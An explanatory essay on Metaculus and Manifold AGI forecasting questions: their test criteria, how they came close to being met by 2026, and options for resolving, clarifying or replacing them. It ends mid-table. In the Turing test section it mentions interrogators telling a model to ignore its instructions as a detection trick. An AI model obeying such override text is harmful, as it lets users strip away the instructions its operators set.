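# Redesigning AGI forecasting questions after the early criteria were nearly met

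## The first AGI questions and how they came close to being met

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the same wide range of reasoning and problem-solving that people can, rather than just one task, such as playing chess. Researchers disagree about when such a system will arrive, and lately about whether one already has. Forecasting platforms ask the public to estimate the date, and each question needs written conditions for what counts as AGI. The best-known conditions date from January 2020. By early 2026, commentators were pointing out that existing chatbots had met all of them except one, which concerns an old video game, although few people regarded those chatbots as AGI.

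### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine how and when someone settles, or "resolves", it. The criteria for an election question can be short because everyone agrees on what winning means. But the meaning of an AGI question depends almost entirely on its criteria, so a forecaster who reads only the headline is forecasting something else.

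Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can forecast, hosts the most quoted AGI questions. When a question asks for a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus combines the curves, giving more weight to recent ones, and publishes a few points from the result. The community median is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened; the lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. Once a question resolves, Metaculus scores each forecaster by how much probability they had put on the actual outcome.

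Manifold is a prediction market site that uses play money (Ṁ). Users buy shares in YES or NO, and the price serves as the probability. The creator of a market normally decides how it resolves, so much depends on one person's wording. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market that once stood at 29%, the creator promised to resolve YES if weak AGI had been achieved and industry experts agreed. One would-be trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that "industry experts" are biased. Manifold users also copy questions from Metaculus. *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the strong AGI question, a later Metaculus question with harder tests, and resolves by the same criteria, so it shares any flaw in the original wording.

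On either platform, a rational forecaster predicts the ruling, which may differ from what actually happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complained that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The wording is harsh, but forecasters do gain by finding a loophole before others do.

### Why a question cannot rest on the word "AGI"

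If a question writer had left "AGI" undefined, the events of September 2026 would have forced the judge to decide what the term means. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

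One way around the difficulty is to ask whether a company will claim to have built AGI. Metaculus once had a question on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that it was AGI, and lists the answer as no. Such questions are easy to settle, but they track what companies choose to announce. The other way is to replace the word "AGI" with a set of tests, each with a pass mark, that the question writer hopes only a generally intelligent system could pass in full.

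### The weak AGI question

The best-known attempt at this is Metaculus question 3479, the weak AGI question, which Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened on 18 January 2020. Its starting point was the spread of expert opinion. In one survey half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth of them put that point at 2100 or later. The author wanted a tighter estimate, for a milestone somewhat short of full human ability. The full text, in the copy that appears as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), sets four tests, all of which the author thought a typical college-educated person could easily complete:

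- reliably pass the kind of Turing test that the Loebner Silver Prize called for;
- score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande set;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the exam pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from visual input and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

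A single "unified" system has to do all four. To illustrate the word, the author said the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress aloud while playing the game. The requirement was meant to exclude a collection of specialist programs presented as one system.

The unified rule is both weaker and stricter than it may look. It is weaker because a developer could satisfy it by training one large language model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. The same network would then handle all four tests and could explain its answers, with no separate game-playing part, even though it had been prepared specifically for those tests. The rule is stricter because one model must pass every test, while the usual tally of progress credits the Turing test, the Winograd set and the SAT to three different models. A newer model can presumably do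 whatever its predecessors could, but someone still has to demonstrate it.

The question resolves on a direct demonstration, or on a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. OpenAI could therefore in principle settle it with a press release, but Brockman's remarks would not be enough, because they were about AGI in general and not any of the four tests. If people dispute a case, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The resolution date is then the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, which may be well before the vote.

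Other forecasts depend on this one. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between a (weak) AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer from 357 forecasters is 28.1 months. If AGI is falsely ruled to have arrived because a system meets the wording of the criteria but not their intent, that count could start too early.

### The Turing test and the end of the Loebner Prize

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The American inventor Hugh Loebner launched the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, in 1990. Each year the judges gave an award to the most human-seeming program. There was also a silver medal and $25,000 for the first program that judges could not distinguish from a person by text, but no program ever won them.

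The weak AGI question tied one of its criteria to the Loebner Prize, a contest that ended in 2020, the year the question opened. The organisers had last run the contest in its traditional form in 2018. In 2019 they dropped the human competitors and let the public chat with programs that everyone knew to be programs. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), drew five forecasters, whose median was July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous on 14 March 2025. The weak AGI question avoids that outcome only because its author wrote "of the type that would win", which leaves room for some other test of equal difficulty.

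*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, reconstructs the format of the later finals, which indicates what a test of equal difficulty would involve. Each of four judges questioned four pairs, each made up of one program and one person, for 25 minutes a pair, and a program had to fool half the judges to take silver. The post rates this as the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. The post also notes that even a perfect imitator would sometimes lose by chance. If each of four judges can only guess at random, the chance that at least two mistake the program for the person is 11 in 16, so a flawless program would miss the silver medal nearly a third of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a system pass "reliably".

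Metaculus administrators have since narrowed the reading of the criterion. After seeing in old transcripts that judges gave the chatbots Winograd schemas, they said they interpret it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

The evidence people cite for a pass comes from a different kind of judge. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, won 73% of its games, so interrogators chose it considerably more often than the actual human. Without the persona, it won 36%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators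 were paying attention, won 23%.

This is a careful experiment, with preregistered hypotheses, 1,023 games and a replication across the two groups, but it falls well short of a Loebner final. The median game had eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, and an informed judge with 25 minutes would surely use such tactics often. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass, in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to cause the model difficulty. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, which is about what guessing would give.

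If ordinary judges and short chats are enough, GPT-4.5 became the first system to meet the Turing criterion in March 2025. On the administrators' reading, the matter is still open, and with the prize gone, no standing institution has a reason to run the harder test. *RogueAI* (2026) observes that models now routinely pass casual imitation games, but few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence. It suggests this is because fluent text used to be a scarce sign of thought and is now common.

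### Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test using these sentences in 2012 as an improvement on the Turing test. He thought a machine could not get the answers right without knowledge of the world.

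The most widely circulated tally of which models met the criteria comes from Stefan Schubert, a researcher, and was shared by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), it lists GPT-4.5 as meeting the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, with only the Atari game outstanding. Blockchain.News reported that Mollick had already made the same point in February 2026.

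On a strict reading, GPT-3 did not meet the Winograd criterion, though the tally credits it with doing so. OpenAI reported scores of about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4 on Winogrande, which the question names as an example of a robust version of the test. Both are below the required 90%. GPT-3 came close to 90% on the older and smaller Winograd set, which is perhaps where the claim comes from. Models have improved enormously since, and it would be very surprising if the best ones of 2026 fell short, but the criterion was met later than the tally implies.

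SAT mathematics is the clearest pass. The question sets the threshold at the 75th percentile, or about 600 points out of 800, and OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700. The summary in Blockchain.News misstates the threshold as 75% accuracy. Two other conditions could still put the pass in dispute. The system must work only from images of the pages, and the March 2023 text of the question also allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit that is missing from other copies of the criteria. Developers train large language models on vast amounts of internet text and seldom publish the data, so no outsider could have verified compliance, and a strict judge might have had to fail every modern model on the training-data limit alone.

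### Montezuma's Revenge

The remaining test, Montezuma's Revenge, looked like a sensible choice in 2020. In 2013 researchers had shown that a neural network could learn to play Atari games such as Breakout and Pong from the pixels on the screen, by trial and error, using the score as its guide. Montezuma's Revenge was harder. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, explains that long stretches of the game give no reward, so a program that learns from its score has nothing to learn from and would have to plan far ahead. The player must cross a room of hazards just to pick up the first key. The 100-hour cap was meant to exclude systems that succeed by sheer repetition.

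Montezuma's Revenge was still hard for programs learning from little data in 2025. *PoE-World* (2025) compared several methods on the game, including a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and only the paper's own system scored above zero, which in that experiment meant collecting the first key. That system used an on-screen object detector that the researchers had patched by hand, whereas the weak AGI question permits only visual input. Forecasters still expected AI to learn the game soon. A related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), sets a limit of under 30 minutes of play, and in late 2025 its estimate was 29 April 2026.

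Then general-purpose models became able to play video games. In September 2026 Joey Krug ran GPT-6 Astra on Montezuma's Revenge. According to second-hand accounts, the model got through level 3 in a set-up that paused the game while it reasoned, and Krug doubted that this met the question's exact terms. These accounts may be unreliable, since they also credit Krug with Astra's run through the puzzle game Portal, which the technology news site Notebookcheck attributes to a user called CozyBlaze.

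The Portal run at least shows what pausing involves. The game froze whenever Astra needed to think, then resumed to play out the next moves. The harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory and what it carries from one step to the next, consisted of a modified pause tool and a connector that pressed the buttons. The run took about 24 hours and 3,300 tool calls and cost under $600. CozyBlaze cut it down to a video of about two hours.

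If Krug's run worked in a similar way, the 100-hour cap is probably not the obstacle, since a day of thinking and playing fits within it and the word "equivalent" allows a judge to count game time alone. It is less clear that the run would count as "real-time play". Much of the difficulty of Montezuma's Revenge lies in timing jumps over moving hazards, and a person who could freeze the screen before every jump would be playing an easier game. Getting through three levels also does not establish that the model entered all 24 rooms, which the criterion requires. The model may not have had to "learn" the game from "just visual inputs" either, because a language model has very likely read maps and walkthroughs of a famous game from 1984. The question's author in 2020 had in mind a program that starts from nothing, and did not need to say so because no other kind of program could play.

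These objections have little to do with whether Astra is generally intelligent. In the GPT-4 era, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible?* anticipated this problem. The commenter called the criteria other than the Turing test relatively easy and was amused that a system built for text might fail to qualify merely because it did not play an Atari game.

### Why the forecast moved later

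In February 2021 the forecast stood at 2036, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). It fell steeply during the rise of large language models, with the median at one point as early as 18 October 2025. It then moved later again, even as people were marking the criteria as met.

| Recorded | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 28 Dec 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 |
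| August 2025 | 9 Jan 2026 | 19 Apr 2027 | 5 Jun 2030 |
| October 2025 | – | 17 Oct 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | 20 Feb 2028 | – |
| June 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | Mar 2032 |
| July 2026 (probably) | 23 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 1 Nov 2029 |

The median is later partly because the question requires a single system to meet every criterion, so a later median need not reflect pessimism about AI. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which a single system first passes each test, the question resolves at the latest of them, T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄). The probability that it resolves by a given date therefore cannot exceed the probability for the test least likely to be passed by then. Once forecasters expect a system to pass the SAT and Winograd schema tests early, seeing one do so barely changes the forecast, which depends almost entirely on the game and the strict version of the Turing test.

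The median date also moves later when time passes without a resolution. In July 2025 Metaculus showed a 25% chance that the date would fall before 28 December 2025. If that day arrives without a resolution and forecasters change their minds about nothing else, they must remove the first 25% of the probability and scale up the remaining 75%. The new median is then at the 62.5% point of the old curve (25 + 37.5), halfway in probability between the old median and the old upper quartile. If the probability is spread evenly between those two dates, the new median falls in November 2028, a year and a half later than before. That assumption is crude, since such curves usually thin out with time and the true shift would be smaller. But the actual median in February 2026 was 20 February 2028, less than ten months later than the July median, and waiting alone could produce a shift of that size. The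 median's small shift to an earlier date in August 2025 hardly affects this.

Forecasters must also guess whether anyone will bother to build and demonstrate a qualifying system. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion suspected that OpenAI might already have the means to build one, and that most of the uncertainty was about when doing so would become worthwhile for a company. Laboratories gain little from mastering a 1984 video game or meeting the standard for a defunct prize. A forecaster can believe that the ability exists today and still expect the question to resolve years from now, because resolution requires a demonstration, a credible statement or a vote.

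The most recent median breaks the trend, moving from 23 June 2028 in June 2026 to 3 September 2027 in the latest copies of the Metaculus page, nearly ten months earlier. Those copies carry two dates, 26 July and 26 October 2026, with identical numbers. July seems more likely, because the lower quartile in earlier copies was about five months after the copy's date, while the latest one would have been a month in the past by late October. October is still possible, because the question can resolve to a past date and the number of comments had jumped from 617 to 682 since June. If July is right, the median moved before the release of GPT-6 Astra and before Krug's run, so it reflects neither. Metaculus had not resolved the question at that point, and the question is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200.

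## Deciding whether an almost-met question has been met

A platform with an almost-met question can resolve it, clarify its wording, annul it, or leave it open and start a successor question, a new one meant to cover what the old one was supposed to cover. Metaculus has so far left the weak AGI question open and has not listed an official replacement. Apparently, neither its staff nor the question's author has publicly ruled on whether any model has qualified. The closest thing to a ruling is the administrators' narrower reading of the Turing test.

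### What each option would do

Metaculus resolves questions according to their written text. Its FAQ compares resolution criteria to a legal contract: two people who read them carefully should end up forecasting the same thing, and it is unfair if one of them gets a bad score for a reasonable reading. So if a system clearly met the text of the weak AGI question, the administrators should resolve the question, even if the system was unimpressive. Forecasters who had studied the wording would be rewarded as promised, and those who had forecast "real" AGI would lose points, arguably deservedly.

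A false resolution would mostly harm outsiders. The published forecast would end at a date in, say, September 2026, and journalists would report that the best-known AGI question had resolved. Few readers would look at the four tests. Metaculus can re-resolve a question if it finds that the original ruling was wrong given the information available at the time. That would cover a faked demonstration, but probably not a badly written question that people later regretted.

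Clarifying the wording is less drastic, but it changes the question for people who have already forecast. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* describe changes after a question opens as "highly discouraged". The FAQ says a clarification is most appropriate when a question has not been open long, when its criteria conflict, or when the new text adds detail without changing the meaning much. The weak AGI question has been open for almost seven years, so the first reason does not apply.

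The administrators' reading of the Turing criterion shows how hard it is to add detail to a question without changing its meaning. Asking for well-informed judges is faithful to how the Loebner Prize worked, but it worsened the forecast of anyone who had counted GPT-4.5's five-minute chats as a pass, though nothing about AI had changed. A clarification also makes the published series harder to interpret, because some of the later movement in the median comes from the new wording and a reader of the chart cannot tell how much.

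Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but its wording doesn't determine the answer. Outsiders cannot check whether a system meets the weak AGI question's limit on SAT exams in the training data, which is a reason to resolve that question as ambiguous. The end of the Loebner Prize looks more like a reason to annul it, but a weak one, because Metaculus normally replaces a defunct source with a functional equivalent.

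Either way, nobody gets a score, which for the weak AGI question would discard the work of about 1,800 forecasters. Metaculus can limit the loss when a question has separate parts. In *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, it annulled the part on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and resolved the other three. The weak AGI question can't be split this way because one system has to pass all four tests. Annulment also loses goodwill. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten was "especially disappointed" to lose a favourite 2025 question, about an AI placing a Starbucks order.

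The Manifold equivalent is to resolve a market as N/A, which returns the traders' money. In the discussion under Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one participant argued that a trader's demand for N/A is a strong sign that the market should not resolve that way, and that people should ask about unclear wording before they bet. Another said traders often don't ask about a loophole in public because someone else may read the creator's answer first and take the profit. If a platform annuls freely, traders have even less reason to ask, since they can keep quiet about a problem and complain only if the bet goes badly.

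Leaving the old question open and starting a successor keeps the agreement with existing forecasters and leaves the old series intact. But journalists will go on quoting the old number, and the old question may still resolve incorrectly. Because it runs until 2200, forecasters who believe that nobody will ever bother to meet the criteria will not live to see their forecasts scored.

Even so, this seems the best option for the weak AGI question, provided Metaculus also changes the title. Its guidelines already say that a title should not mislead readers about how a question might resolve. A title such as "When will one AI system pass these four tests from 2020?" would remove much of the public confusion without changing the criteria forecasters have used.

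### Is a model allowed to pause the game?

All these options assume that someone can tell whether the criteria have been met, which may depend on how a few words are read. In Joey Krug's run of GPT-6 Astra on Montezuma's Revenge, the game stopped while the model reasoned. The phrases at issue in the question's full text, as Our World in Data copied it, are "standard controls" and "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play".

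The wording makes it easy to argue against the pause. AI researchers normally use the Atari 2600 version of the game, and that console's joystick has one button and no way to pause, so a pause is not a standard control. "Real-time play" sounds like play at the game's ordinary speed.

But the wording supports allowing the pause more than it first seems to. "Standard controls" limits what a player can send to the game, and a game frozen from outside by the harness still receives only joystick moves. "Real-time" appears only as part of a unit of measurement. Researchers run Atari games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and the usual one advances only after the AI has chosen its next move. So the programs the author had in mind in 2020 already had a pause before every decision, though they needed only a fraction of a second.

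An emulator can also run much faster than a console, so researchers count the frames a program has played and convert them into hours. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. This explains why the author wrote "the equivalent of", which would be an odd phrase if the system had to play at normal speed.

A pause tool does give a model an extra control, since the model decides when to stop. But an emulator that waits before every move gives a program at least as much leeway, and nobody in 2020 thought that this disqualified a program.

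The question's intent supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Pausing removes the need for quick reactions, and a system that needs a minute to plan a jump lacks an ability that people have. But this game was hard for AI because rewards were scarce, not because it was fast. Having read a walkthrough helps with scarce rewards and pausing doesn't, so the word "learn" is a more serious obstacle for Astra than "real-time".

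A judge should therefore allow the pause but still decline to resolve the question on Krug's run, because there isn't enough evidence that the model entered all 24 rooms. Saving and reloading the game would be different, because a harness that restored the game after each death would let the model repeat a jump until it worked. The 100-hour limit would then barely constrain the model unless the judge also counted the failed attempts.

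A judge can generally use the author's intent to choose between two fair readings of unclear words, but not to override clear ones. "Real-time play" is unclear enough for the author's intent to matter. The requirement of "all 24 rooms" is clear, so a judge who waived it because Astra is obviously capable would break the contract with everyone who had relied on it.

### The three routes to resolution

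The strong AGI question, as copied in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, can resolve in three ways, "whichever comes first": a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. The weak AGI question has the same demonstration and statement routes but involves the committee only if people dispute a case. On the strong question, the committee could therefore declare that AGI has arrived without any demonstration, and a developer's statement could settle the question before the committee met.

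A demonstration is the best evidence, but someone has to carry it out. Traders pressed the creator of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on what would happen if nobody ever ran a Loebner-style test. The creator said he would go by his own view and the experts', which replaces the demonstration with opinion. Requiring a demonstration avoids this but may delay resolution for a long time.

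Checking a demonstration also takes a lot of work. A judge would need transcripts of the Turing test and a record of the rooms visited, and would have to confirm that the same system did everything. Metaculus now rejects most proposed questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, with exceptions for important ones.

Resolving a question by **a developer's statement** takes much less work. The statement must come from the system's developers, be confident and credible, and concern an existing system's ability to meet the listed criteria. Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived", posted on X on 6 September 2026, is a good test of this route. It was confident, but Nvidia sold the chips and did not build the model. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also put $30 billion into OpenAI in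 February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's Texas data centre. TechSpot (2026) adds that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and if he was right then, Astra cannot have been the first AGI.

Greg Brockman does speak for a developer, but he hedged. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him saying "I think we're there", but Fortune (2026) reports that he also called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era has begun. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. A question that resolves to a date cannot use a statement that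 leaves open which model it is about. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes Brockman as calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

AGI Society found that Brockman specified no definition of AGI, but The Next Web reported that he was using the one in OpenAI's charter. The Next Web gives that definition as systems generally smarter than humans, while Information Age quotes the charter as referring to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The disagreement hardly matters for deciding whether the question has been met, because neither version mentions SAT papers or an Atari game. Neither man's statement meets the written criteria.

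However, the route worked only because the claims were so vague. If Brockman had said that Astra could meet all four Metaculus criteria, the only safeguard left would have been the word "credible", and forecasters would have had to argue about whether to believe a company's claims about a product it wanted to sell.

**The committee** is supposed to settle such arguments. The question's author, whom Metaculus lists only as "Anthony", is probably Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks and benefits of technologies such as AI. The author presumably knows better than anyone what the question was intended to mean. But one person picks the other two voters, and experts disagree so much on this subject that the choice may decide the result. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told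 Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. A committee with two members like Walsh would probably vote differently from one with two OpenAI researchers.

The committee's remaining authority is also unclear. Metaculus's current guidelines don't allow new questions to give their authors the power to resolve them, and its FAQ reserves that power for administrators, but forecasters would get a vote under the 2020 text. Metaculus now has Resolution Councils for very important questions. The criteria name a person or group to make the ruling, and Metaculus may replace anyone who is unavailable. A council would suit an AGI question better than a committee that depends on one author being willing to serve decades later.

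### Questions that depend on the ruling

A false resolution would also distort any forecast that counts from the arrival of AGI. The question on how many months separate AGI from superintelligence has "(weak) AGI" in its title, so it presumably counts from the date set by the weak AGI question. Suppose weak AGI in the intended sense arrives in September 2027 and superintelligence follows 28 months later, in January 2030. The current median forecast of 28.1 months would be almost exactly right. If Metaculus had wrongly resolved the weak AGI question as met in September 2026, the recorded gap would be 40 months, and the same forecast would look a year too short.

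It is harder to tell what would happen to Metaculus' *AGI Outcomes* (2023), a series of 56 questions on the long-term consequences of AGI. Its introduction does not specify whether the weak question, the strong question or some other text defines "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", so a forecaster has to check the criteria of each question. The latest median forecasts are September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for strong AGI, so "five years after AGI" could mean 2032 or 2035, depending on the definition.

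Metaculus has a number of questions in that form, and the forecasts assume enormous changes:

| Five years after AGI | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% | 17.7–55.6% |
| World economic growth per year | 7.41% | 3.38–11.6% |
| Humans extinct | 1% chance | – |

In 2025 the US employment ratio was a little under 60%, and the world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year. If a false resolution started the forecast period and the economy then carried on much as before, both outcomes would fall outside the middle half of the forecast. Forecasters would appear to have greatly overestimated the effects of AGI, even though their forecasts assumed AGI existed. The error on the extinction question would be more worrying, because it would record a reassuring "no" for five years in which there was no AGI to cause harm.

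Annulling the weak AGI question would not necessarily protect forecasts on questions that depend on it, since any question that takes its start date from it would then have no start date. Writers of dependent questions can reduce this risk by defining AGI in each question and stating what happens if the parent question is annulled or re-resolved.

### Written rules or a trusted judge

Some forecasters have concluded that no list of tests is adequate. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the market's creator will be comfortable calling the system that resolves the strong question AGI. Traders put the chance of a false resolution at 76%, but there were only seven of them, so this is weak evidence.

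Daniel Reeves (dreev on Manifold) wrote a market on the year AGI arrives that is meant not to "accidentally resolve YES on a technicality". It resolves according to the spirit of the question, guided by whether an AI can serve as a drop-in remote worker. Passing a long, adversarial Turing test is necessary but not enough. Reeves will not rely on a developer's word alone and promises to err on the side of disbelief, so the statements of September 2026 would not have settled this market either. A system that might qualify in principle does not count until someone has turned it into something that meets the criteria.

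Reeves has added several safeguards against arbitrary rulings. In the market's description, he told people not to trade until they had asked enough questions to be satisfied with the FAQ, which he extends as new cases arise. He has promised to explain his reasoning, listen to good-faith objections and hand the final decision to someone else if necessary. He also discloses that he is betting in the market.

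That is a conflict of interest, and disclosure only partly deals with it. Reeves writes the FAQ, so even an honest answer to a trader's question can change the value of his own shares, and he decides when a dispute is serious enough to hand over. The creator of the 2025 weak AGI market was in a more awkward position. He said he basically expected the system to be weak AGI but was betting NO because he doubted that industry experts would recognise it as such, and he would also judge whether the experts agreed.

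An evolving FAQ has the same drawback as a clarification on Metaculus. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, traders objected when Reeves discussed adding detailed Turing test criteria to a market that was already open. One had bet because the market did not rely on a Turing test, and expected it to resolve YES only when AGI was obvious to ordinary people, so the new criteria would have changed what that trader was betting on.

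A trusted judge can reject an absurd result, which a fixed list of tests cannot do. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's opinions as well as the technology, and the judge may change their mind or leave the platform before AGI arrives. A question writer who wants a judge should name one who holds no position in the market, name a replacement, and limit the judge to disputes that the written criteria leave open. Reeves has promised to outsource the decision, which partly meets these conditions, but traders do not know in advance who would decide.

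## Harder bundles of tests and the long adversarial Turing test

Most question writers have kept a written list of tests and made the tests harder. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, did so as early as August 2020, when he opened the strong AGI question on Metaculus. The weak AGI question was seven months old and no system was near meeting its criteria, but Barnett was already dissatisfied with them.

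### The strong AGI question

According to the copy on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single unified system has to meet four criteria, each of which at least some humans could meet:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people and with suitable robotic hardware;
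- score at least 75% on every task in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

The Turing test is "adversarial" because the judges are instructed to identify the computer and to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. The question text doesn't specify how many judges are needed or how many the system must fool. Metaculus administrators decide whether a test was well designed. The system must pass "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough. A system that would pass one test in twenty has a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts, so a developer who kept trying and published only the success would probably meet the criterion.

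Someone must have revised some of this wording after people had begun to forecast, because it refers to MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in September 2020, and to a "circa-2021" model kit. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* differs again, requiring a 90% average on MMLU but setting no minimum for each task.

The 75% minimum applied to each of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a system that fell short in even one would fail the requirement. Researchers who rechecked MMLU in 2024 judged more than half of the virology questions they examined to be faulty, often because the answer key was wrong. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore never have reached 75% in that subject.

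Ignoring the minimum score, MMLU is saturated, because OpenAI reported an average above 90% for its o1 model in 2024. APPS is probably saturated too. Developers seem to have stopped reporting scores on it, but it would be surprising if the best coding models of 2026 failed at job-interview exercises. The question remains open because apparently nobody has publicly demonstrated either the Turing test or the Ferrari task to the required standard.

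Forecasters have nonetheless brought the median date forward by almost two and a half years during 2026. It was September 2032 in Longterm Wiki's March copy and 8 November 2030 in a later copy from Metaculus, which had quartiles in March 2028 and October 2036. The newest copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which lists a blog post from 10 November 2026 among the factors affecting the forecast, gives a median of 15 April 2030.

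### Why the slowest test decides the date

Like the weak AGI question, the strong one resolves only when a single system has passed every test. If AI masters MMLU in 2024, APPS in 2025, the Turing test in 2028 and the Ferrari test in 2033, the question resolves in 2033. It would still resolve in 2033 if a system passed the Turing test in 2026.

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI will pass both written tests by 2030, and gives the Turing test an 80% chance and the Ferrari 50%. The chance of passing all four is 40% if the last two are independent, and 50% if any system able to build the car would also pass the Turing test. If progress in conversation raises the Turing test estimate to 95%, the chance of passing all four rises by at most 7.5 percentage points. If progress in robotics instead raises the Ferrari estimate by the same 15 points, to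 65%, it rises by 12 to 15 points.

If the Ferrari kit is the last item that AI completes, the published date is largely a forecast about robot hands. The criteria let a developer use any "appropriate actuators", but a system would fail, however intelligent it was, if no available hand could hold a tiny screw. A person who has lost the use of their hands could not build the kit either, but would still have general intelligence.

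There is a reasonable case for including the model-building test. Much human work is physical, and building a complicated model involves recognising parts, following a long plan and noticing mistakes. A chatbot also can't do it by recalling text. But a question writer who wants to know about both reasoning and robotics can ask two questions and publish two dates, which is more informative than one date that doesn't show which ability came later.

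A strict bundle can still be too easy in other ways. Apart from the Ferrari, the longest task takes two hours, so a system could pass without being able to manage a project lasting weeks. The creator of the Manifold market on whether the strong question is too weak worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might count, a problem that adding a robotics test doesn't address.

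### Allowing a system to miss some of the tests

A bundle can require only some of its items. On 30 December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* announced a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They agree that eight out of ten would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" in AGI.

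Allowing two failures makes a large difference. If AI has a 90% chance of managing each of ten tasks, independently, it has only a 35% chance of managing all ten but a 93% chance of managing at least eight. The result depends on the third-slowest task, so two badly chosen tasks can't delay it. Marcus and Brundage also left out robotics so the bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

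The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks, so the right-hand column here is an estimate.

| Task | Intended level | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
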